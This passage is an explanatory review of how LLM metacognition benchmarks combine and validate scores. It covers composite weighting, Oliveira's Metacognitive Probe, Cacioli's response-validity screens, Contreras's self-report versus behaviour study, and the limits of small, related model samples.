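Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently items go together, can't settle the question either. The short unawareness scale had a high alpha of 0.85, even though its nine items formed three distinct groups. Alpha increases with the number of items as well as with how closely they correlate. A low alpha may not be a fault in an index whose parts are deliberately different.

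### Four choices that can change the winner

Suppose researchers test how well models state their confidence, withdraw wrong answers and locate mistakes. Model A scores 90, 40 and 50, and model B scores 55, 65 and 65.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60.0 | 61.7 | B |
| Half the weight on the first test | 67.5 | 60.0 | A |
| Equal weights, first test rescaled from 50–90 to 0–100 | 63.3 | 47.5 | A |
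| Geometric mean | 56.5 | 61.5 | B |
| Lowest score | 40.0 | 55.0 | B |

The choice of tests can change the combined score. If researchers add a second version of the confidence test and both models score the same on it as on the first, A leads by 67.5 to 60 in an ordinary average of the four results. Including two similar tests has the same effect as giving one of them double weight, even if nobody intended it.

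Researchers often rescale the scores on each test so that the lowest in the study becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. Suppose the models' scores run from 50 to 90 on the first test and already run from 0 to 100 on the other two. Rescaling turns model A's 90 on the first test into 100 and model B's 55 into 12.5, which puts A well ahead overall. If another model then joins the study and scores 0 on the first test, B's 55 becomes 61.1 and B leads A overall by 63.7 to 63.3, even though neither model's answers have changed.

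A leads whenever the first test has more than about 36 per cent of the weight, if the other two share the rest equally. Equal weights give the first test 33 per cent, so a small change would reverse the result. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement, because it treats a point on each test as worth the same. Someone who wants a model to refer doubtful answers to a human expert may reasonably care most about its confidence. Factor analysis can also supply weights, but it gives more weight to tests that correlate with the others. That makes sense for measuring a common ability, but in an index it may give little weight to an important part that only one test measures.

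Methods of combining scores differ in how much they let strengths offset weaknesses. With an average, A's 90 partly makes up for its 40. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, penalises unevenness and extends B's lead to 5 points. MEDLEY-BENCH's summary score takes this approach. Using only the lowest score allows no offsetting.

*Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease* uses the last rule in a clinical setting. It classified people as unaware if they met any one of three criteria: a clinician judged that they lacked insight, they rated their behaviour better than someone close to them did, or they overestimated their test performance. The disadvantage of this rule is that false positives accumulate. If each criterion wrongly flags 10 per cent of aware people, and these mistakes are independent, the combined rule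 will wrongly flag about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³).

### The Metacognitive Probe

All four choices affect the results for eight models in *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), a single-author preprint from May. The test has five tasks with 78 items in total. Oliveira also gave a shorter version of the test to 69 people, most of whom had a technical background and used AI every day.

| Task | Items | What the model does | Score out of 100 |
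|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | 24 | Answers questions and rates its confidence from 1 to 10 | (*r* + 1) ÷ 2 × 100, where *r* is the correlation between confidence and correctness |
| Epistemic vigilance | 20 | Finds errors in arguments and judges sources | Percentage correct |
| Knowledge boundary | 10 | Says whether it can answer a question | Percentage correct |
| Calibration range | 12 | Answers factual questions and states its confidence from 0 to 100 | 100 × (1 − Brier score), minus up to 30 points if its confidence hardly varies |
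| Reasoning-chain validation | 12 | Looks for a mistake in a worked solution | Percentage correct |

Oliveira acknowledges that the vigilance and reasoning tasks don't include questions about the model's own work. A model that is good at spotting other people's mistakes can therefore raise its total score without knowing anything about its own mistakes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score of the eight models on confidence calibration (88) and the lowest on calibration range (41). On the first task, its confidence was usually higher when it was right. On the second, it stated 100 per cent confidence for 11 of the 12 questions and 95 per cent for the other. If a company had sent only answers with less than 80 per cent confidence to a human reviewer, the reviewer would have seen none of Flash's mistakes on this task.

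Oliveira reports three composite scores. The first averages all five tasks. The second leaves out the knowledge-boundary task, which has new questions that Oliveira had not yet piloted. The third averages 15 runs, ten of which repeat earlier tasks. Oliveira does not claim that any of these scores is a validated measure of metacognition.

| Model | Confidence calibration | Calibration range | Five-task average | Four-task average | 15-run average |
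|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 79 | 81.4 | 80.75 | 82.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76 | 88 | 81.0 | 82.00 | 78.80 |
| GLM-5 | 78 | 71 | 75.6 | 74.25 | 72.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 62 | 74.2 | 74.00 | 73.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 | 41 | 70.6 | 70.25 | 72.00 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 81 | 53 | 69.4 | 68.50 | 69.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73 | 57 | 68.6 | 70.50 | 68.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | 62 | 66.0 | 63.75 | 69.73 |

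Flash and Gemma have almost the same four-task average, so the average does not reveal Flash's flat confidence. A geometric mean would lower Flash's score to 67.3 and Gemma's to 70.0, a small reduction given a gap of 47 points between two tasks. The choice of composite also affects the ranking. Gemma comes fifth on the four-task average, seventh on the five-task average and last on the 15-run average. The two Claude models swap first place, but Oliveira considers the difference between them too small to be meaningful.

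### How solid is the 47-point gap?

Flash's answers show a clear lack of variation in confidence. The size of the gap is less certain because the two scores don't mean the same thing. On the calibration-range task, a model that answered every question correctly with 100 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would score only 70 after the penalties. Oliveira added the penalties so that models couldn't do well by always giving the same figure, and set the penalty thresholds after seeing the data. Across nine pairs of thresholds, the gap ranged from 30 to 56 points. Oliveira also reports unpenalised scores of 60 for Flash and 88 for Sonnet, but applying the published formula to Flash's listed answers gives about 67.

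The grading causes a larger problem. The program marked four of Flash's 12 answers wrong, but two failed only because of how Flash wrote a name. It gave "Robert B. Laughlin" instead of "Robert Laughlin" among the winners of a Nobel Prize, and "Lord Ismay" instead of "Hastings Ismay" as NATO's first secretary-general. Oliveira points out both failures but keeps the score. If those two answers were marked right, Flash would score about 83 before the penalties and 58 after them, and the gap would shrink to about 30 points. Other models may have lost points in the same way, so it isn't clear whether Flash would still come last.

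The confidence-calibration score also depends on the choice of statistic. GLM-5 scored 78, slightly above both Claude models. But when Oliveira used a rank correlation between confidence and correctness, GLM-5 had the lowest value of the eight models (0.12), while Sonnet's was 0.54.

The published scores on the two confidence tasks correlate at about −0.5 across the models. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.3, so this isn't good evidence that the tasks measure opposing abilities. Still, these data don't support treating an average of the two scores as a measure of one ability.

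None of the tasks met both of Oliveira's reliability targets, which were 90 per cent agreement among the 69 people and a Krippendorff's alpha (agreement beyond chance) of at least 0.25. The calibration-range task had an alpha of 0.66 but only 83 per cent agreement, and the other four missed both targets. Oliveira calculated these figures from the participants' right and wrong answers, so they mostly measure whether people found the same items hard and are little help in predicting whether a model would get a similar score on new questions. Repeated runs gave identical or similar results, but they used the same questions, and on a 12-item task one confident mistake lowers the score by about 8 points.

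Oliveira also found no reliable relationship between the composite and any outside measure. The rank correlation between the four-task average and scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was 0.64, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.93. Oliveira had to estimate some models' scores on four other benchmarks from the scores of related models, so does not count the correlations with those benchmarks as evidence of validity.

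## Whether a combined score measures what it claims

A score has construct validity if there is good evidence that it measures the ability it is named after. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), formal checks of construct validity come from psychological testing, where researchers needed them for traits, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. Combining several tests doesn't remove the need for these checks. Oliveira's Metacognitive Probe averages five tasks, but if all five mainly reward general competence, their average is a steadier measure of general competence.

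### Four checks

A score should agree with other measures of the same ability, a property psychologists call convergent validity. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, compared two samples of MMLU exam questions on which the same 20 models had rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The models' AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88, so the ratings gave repeatable results. But the AUROCs from both samples had almost no correlation with how well the same models chose which answers to keep in the Monitoring Battery (rank correlations of −0.07 and 0.07).

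A score also shouldn't reflect things it isn't meant to measure (discriminant validity). Liu and colleagues warn that AUROC can reflect skill at the task. In the atlas of 33 models, however, Cacioli found no correlation between a model's accuracy in a subject area and its AUROC there, with both measured relative to the model's own averages (r = 0.01). This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a more complicated relationship.

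Verbosity can also affect a score. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small models, one of which wrote out its reasoning. That model gave lower confidence when its reasoning was longer, even after allowing for question difficulty (a rank correlation of −0.36). Long reasoning may be a sign of real doubt, or the model may have learned to give lower figures after long passages. Researchers could test whether its confidence is more informative than a word count by checking whether it still separates right from wrong answers of similar length. They also need to allow for questions that are hard for all models, as Moran and Whiting did.

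The third check, criterion validity, is whether a score predicts behaviour that wasn't used to calculate it. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, sorted 20 models into classes by how they kept and withdrew answers, then tested whether the classes predicted how well a user could pick out right answers by trusting the ones a model was most confident in. The best and worst classes differed by 2.8 standard deviations, a very large gap. But he had calculated the classes and the outcome from the same decisions about the same questions, and he has since withdrawn the claim as close to circular. A better criterion would be something like the money a model earns by choosing its own programming contracts.

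Finally, a score should be stable when researchers reword the prompt. The seven small models got 59 to 76 per cent of trivia questions right when the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence figure. When a second prompt asked them to choose one of ten confidence labels, five of the seven got less than 5 per cent right. The second prompt referred to "the answer above" but did not ask for an answer, so many models may have given only a label. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* also warns that apparent gains in metacognition may come from the prompt template.

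Stability across model versions is harder to judge because the ability may have changed. Cacioli therefore retested one model, GLM-5, after three months. On 598 shared questions, 98.5 per cent of its answers were right or wrong in both tests alike, but its confidence figures from the two tests correlated at only 0.71, and its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76. A rise of that size in AUROC between two versions would be weak evidence that the newer one monitors itself better.

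### The multitrait-multimethod table

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced a way to run the first two checks together. Researchers measure at least two abilities by at least two methods each, then compare all the correlations. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used this approach to test personality questionnaires on language models. It required scores for the same trait on two questionnaires to correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, by an average of more than 0.40.

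Suppose researchers want to measure how well models judge an answer they have given (hindsight) and how well they predict success before trying (foresight). They measure each with percentage ratings and with choices that affect a score. These are invented correlations across models, with each test's reliability in brackets:

| | Hindsight, ratings | Foresight, ratings | Hindsight, choices | Foresight, choices |
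|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight, ratings | (0.85) | | | |
| Foresight, ratings | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Hindsight, choices | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Foresight, choices | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

The two tests of hindsight correlate at only 0.25, and the two tests of foresight at 0.20. Tests meant to measure different abilities correlate more strongly when they share a method, at 0.60 for ratings and 0.55 for choices. The scores therefore mostly reflect how a model handles ratings or choices. A researcher who used only ratings might have concluded from the 0.60 correlation that hindsight and foresight depend on one capacity.

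If the method hardly mattered and the two abilities were separate, the 0.25 and 0.20 would be the highest correlations in the table. If both abilities instead depended on one capacity, all six correlations would be high and similar. The table should also include a test of ordinary accuracy to control for general competence.

### Screening for distorted answering

A person who answers "true" to every item on a psychiatric questionnaire, or denies every problem, gets a score that reflects that habit rather than their condition. Two widely used questionnaires, the MMPI-3 and the Personality Assessment Inventory, therefore contain validity scales, which clinicians check before interpreting anything else. In April 2026, Cacioli adapted these scales to language models in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, using the Monitoring Battery's data on 20 models and 524 items.

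He defined six indices and kept their clinical abbreviations:

| Index | What it measures | Uninterpretable if |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers the model keeps | 95% or more |
| K | Share of wrong answers it bets on | No fixed limit |
| F | Share of answers it withdraws on items where at least 85% of models keep theirs | 50% or more |
| Fp | Share of right answers it withdraws | 50% or more |
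| RBS | Share of right answers withdrawn minus share of wrong answers withdrawn | Above 0 |
| TRIN | Share of its more common response, keep or withdraw | No fixed limit |

Four models exceeded at least one limit: DeepSeek-R1 (F, Fp and RBS), Gemini 3.1 Pro (L and RBS), Qwen 80B Think (L) and Gemma 3 1B (RBS). Cacioli advised against interpreting any data on these models' self-monitoring.

Cacioli offered several kinds of evidence that the indices worked. L and K correlated at 0.82 and F and Fp at 0.99, while L and F were almost unrelated (−0.10). A principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis, found two dimensions that accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation. He compared these dimensions to patients' tendencies to under-report and over-report their problems. He also tested the limits on eight artificial answering policies and considered all eight correctly classified.

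### What the formulas guarantee

Much of this evidence follows from how Cacioli defined the indices. RBS is the battery's withdraw delta with the sign reversed, and contains no information beyond L and Fp:

RBS = Fp − (1 − L)

TRIN can be calculated from L, Fp and the model's accuracy. F and Fp count withdrawals on many of the same items, because when nearly all models keep their answers to an item, those answers are usually right. L and K both describe a model's wrong answers, and most models rarely bet on an answer they have withdrawn.

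Six indices that overlap this much will correlate strongly and reduce to a few components almost regardless of how the models behave. DeepSeek-R1 strengthened the pattern because it scored nearly four standard deviations above average on both F and Fp. Among 20 models, one model that extreme accounts for about three-quarters of a correlation of 0.99. To show that models have two response styles, researchers would need to calculate the indices from separate sets of questions.

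A more serious weakness is that the screen passed one of the artificial policies that keeps 80 per cent of answers at random. On average, this policy's L is 80 per cent, its Fp is 20 per cent and its RBS is 0. Cacioli counted the pass as a success because the policy varies its responses, but its choices carry no information about which answers are right. Clinical questionnaires have separate scales for random answering.

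The best evidence in the study is the correlation, item by item, between keeping an answer and being right. A random policy scores about 0 on this measure and a perfect monitor scores 1. The average was 0.18 for the 16 models that Cacioli considered interpretable and −0.20 for the other four, a difference of 2.2 standard deviations. He presented this as a non-circular test. However, with *a* as the share of answers that are right and *k* as the share the model keeps, the correlation is:

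r = −RBS × √(a(1 − a) ÷ k(1 − k))

A positive RBS therefore always means a negative correlation. Three of the four rejected models had a positive RBS, so their correlations could not have been positive. Only Qwen 80B Think's correlation (0.05) could have been either positive or negative. The comparison between the groups mostly reflects how Cacioli formed them, but the individual correlations are still useful. They were significantly positive in 14 of the 16 interpretable models, although the average, 0.18, was weak.

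### The corrected screen

In the second version of *Screen Before You Interpret*, dated November 2026, Cacioli replaces these results. In one task with free-text answers, DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 questions. The software recorded nearly all of the models' refusals as answers they had kept and bet on, and the grading program marked R1's refusals as wrong. This made R1 seem to keep its wrong answers and withdraw its right ones. The grading program had also marked right answers wrong because of notation, for example when an answer gave a formula for the golden ratio instead of its name. The new analysis leaves this task out and uses the other 452 items.

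The correlation between L and F is now −0.65 instead of −0.10, so it is no longer evidence that they reflect independent styles. Cacioli has also dropped the component analysis because of the exact dependence between indices.

A model now passes only if its decisions measurably track correctness. In simulations, this rule lowers the pass rate of the random policy that keeps 80 per cent of answers from about half to 2 or 3 per cent. Fifteen of the 20 models pass, including Gemma 3 1B, which the first version had rejected. R1 fails because it withdrew 95 per cent of its right answers. The results for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano are undecided because their decisions had no detectable relationship with correctness.

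The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 80B Think are undecided because the models made too few mistakes. Gemini kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, and Qwen kept 26 of its 27. Cacioli fails a model for keeping everything only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for L exceeds 90 per cent. If a model keeps all *n* of its wrong answers, that lower end is *n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84), so even such a model must make at least 35 mistakes to fail.

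The corrected screen is more careful, but many of its verdicts are fragile. When Cacioli repeatedly screened a random half of the items, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90 per cent of the time. He also chose the new rules using the same data and hasn't tested them on new data. For stated confidence, the result depends on the cut-off for counting a figure as high. If the cut-off is 50, almost all the figures from 24 of the 33 atlas models are above it, so those models fail. But 28 or 29 models pass if the cut-off is between 90 and 95.

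The screen can identify data that are too uniform or too sparse to interpret. Passing it is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because question difficulty alone could explain a pass.

### Comparing self-descriptions with behaviour

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, June 2026) is a better example of criterion validity because it compares models' descriptions of themselves with what people see. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical behaviour of language models, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models. The answers to 100 of the items formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None of these is awareness of errors, so the study is relevant here for its method.

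The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the same factors appeared in both halves of the data. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was only 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

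Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of this gap. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor. They also agreed fairly well with the ratings of three language models acting as judges (0.51 on average). Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-descriptions and human ratings, but self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

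The questionnaire also failed a test of convergent validity. Some items asked directly about a tendency, and others described a scenario and asked what the model would do. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

The results also differed by judge, with self-described responsiveness correlating at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the language models' ratings persisted after Contreras controlled for length and formatting. The difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) in a single test, and he didn't correct for the other tests he ran, so it needs repeating. If the difference appears again, researchers who check a model's self-descriptions only against other language models' ratings may find more agreement than they would with people's ratings.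 The same concern applies to MEDLEY-BENCH's articulation marks, which language models awarded.

### Few models, and related ones

Studies that compare models treat each model as one case, however many questions it answers. The atlas contains 46,157 scored answers, but a correlation across its models has a sample size of 33. Asking more questions makes each model's score more precise but does not increase that sample size.

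To calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r*, statisticians convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and convert the results back. These are the 95 per cent intervals for the numbers of models in Oliveira's probe, the Monitoring Battery and the atlas:

| Observed correlation | 8 models | 20 models | 33 models |
|---|---|---|---|
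| 0 | −0.70 to 0.70 | −0.44 to 0.44 | −0.34 to 0.34 |
| 0.5 | −0.32 to 0.89 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.19 to 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 to 0.96 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.63 to 0.90 |

An observed correlation of 0.5 across eight models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly negative to nearly perfect. With 33 models, researchers can rule out zero but can't tell a weak relationship from a strong one. Narrowing that range to about 0.1 on each side of 0.5 would take more than 200 models. Contreras calculates that even detecting a true correlation of 0.4 with 80 per cent probability would take about 50.

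These intervals also assume that the models are independent, which they aren't. Models from one developer often share training text and methods, and two versions may start from the same base model. In the corrected battery data, all four Gemini models kept between 86 and 96 per cent of their wrong answers. This may reflect a single training decision at Google, and if so, the four results are closer to one observation than to four.

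Calculated from the scores that Cacioli published for the atlas, about half of the variation in overall AUROC lies between the seven model families. If family made no difference, only about a fifth would. For two otherwise unrelated tests, a rough formula for the number of independent cases is:

independent cases ≈ models ÷ (1 + (family size − 1) × s₁ × s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how alike models in the same family are on each test, from 0 (no more alike than other models) to 1 (identical). The atlas scores give an s of about 0.46, and the average model belongs to a family of between five and six models. If family resemblance were equally strong on a second test, the 33 models would provide as much information as about 17 independent ones. The interval around a correlation of 0.5 would then widen to about 0.03 to 0.79.

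Scores on two tests can also correlate without a shared capacity when models from the same developer are trained in similar ways. Suppose one developer trains its models both to vary their stated confidence and to withdraw doubtful answers, and another developer does neither. Scores on tests of these two behaviours will correlate across the developers' models, even if separate mechanisms produce the behaviours.

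Researchers can partly check for this by repeating the analysis with one model family left out at a time, although this leaves even fewer models to analyse. When Contreras did so, most of his factors remained, but the verbosity factor changed substantially without OpenAI's four models. Its similarity to the original fell to 0.61, where 1 means identical.
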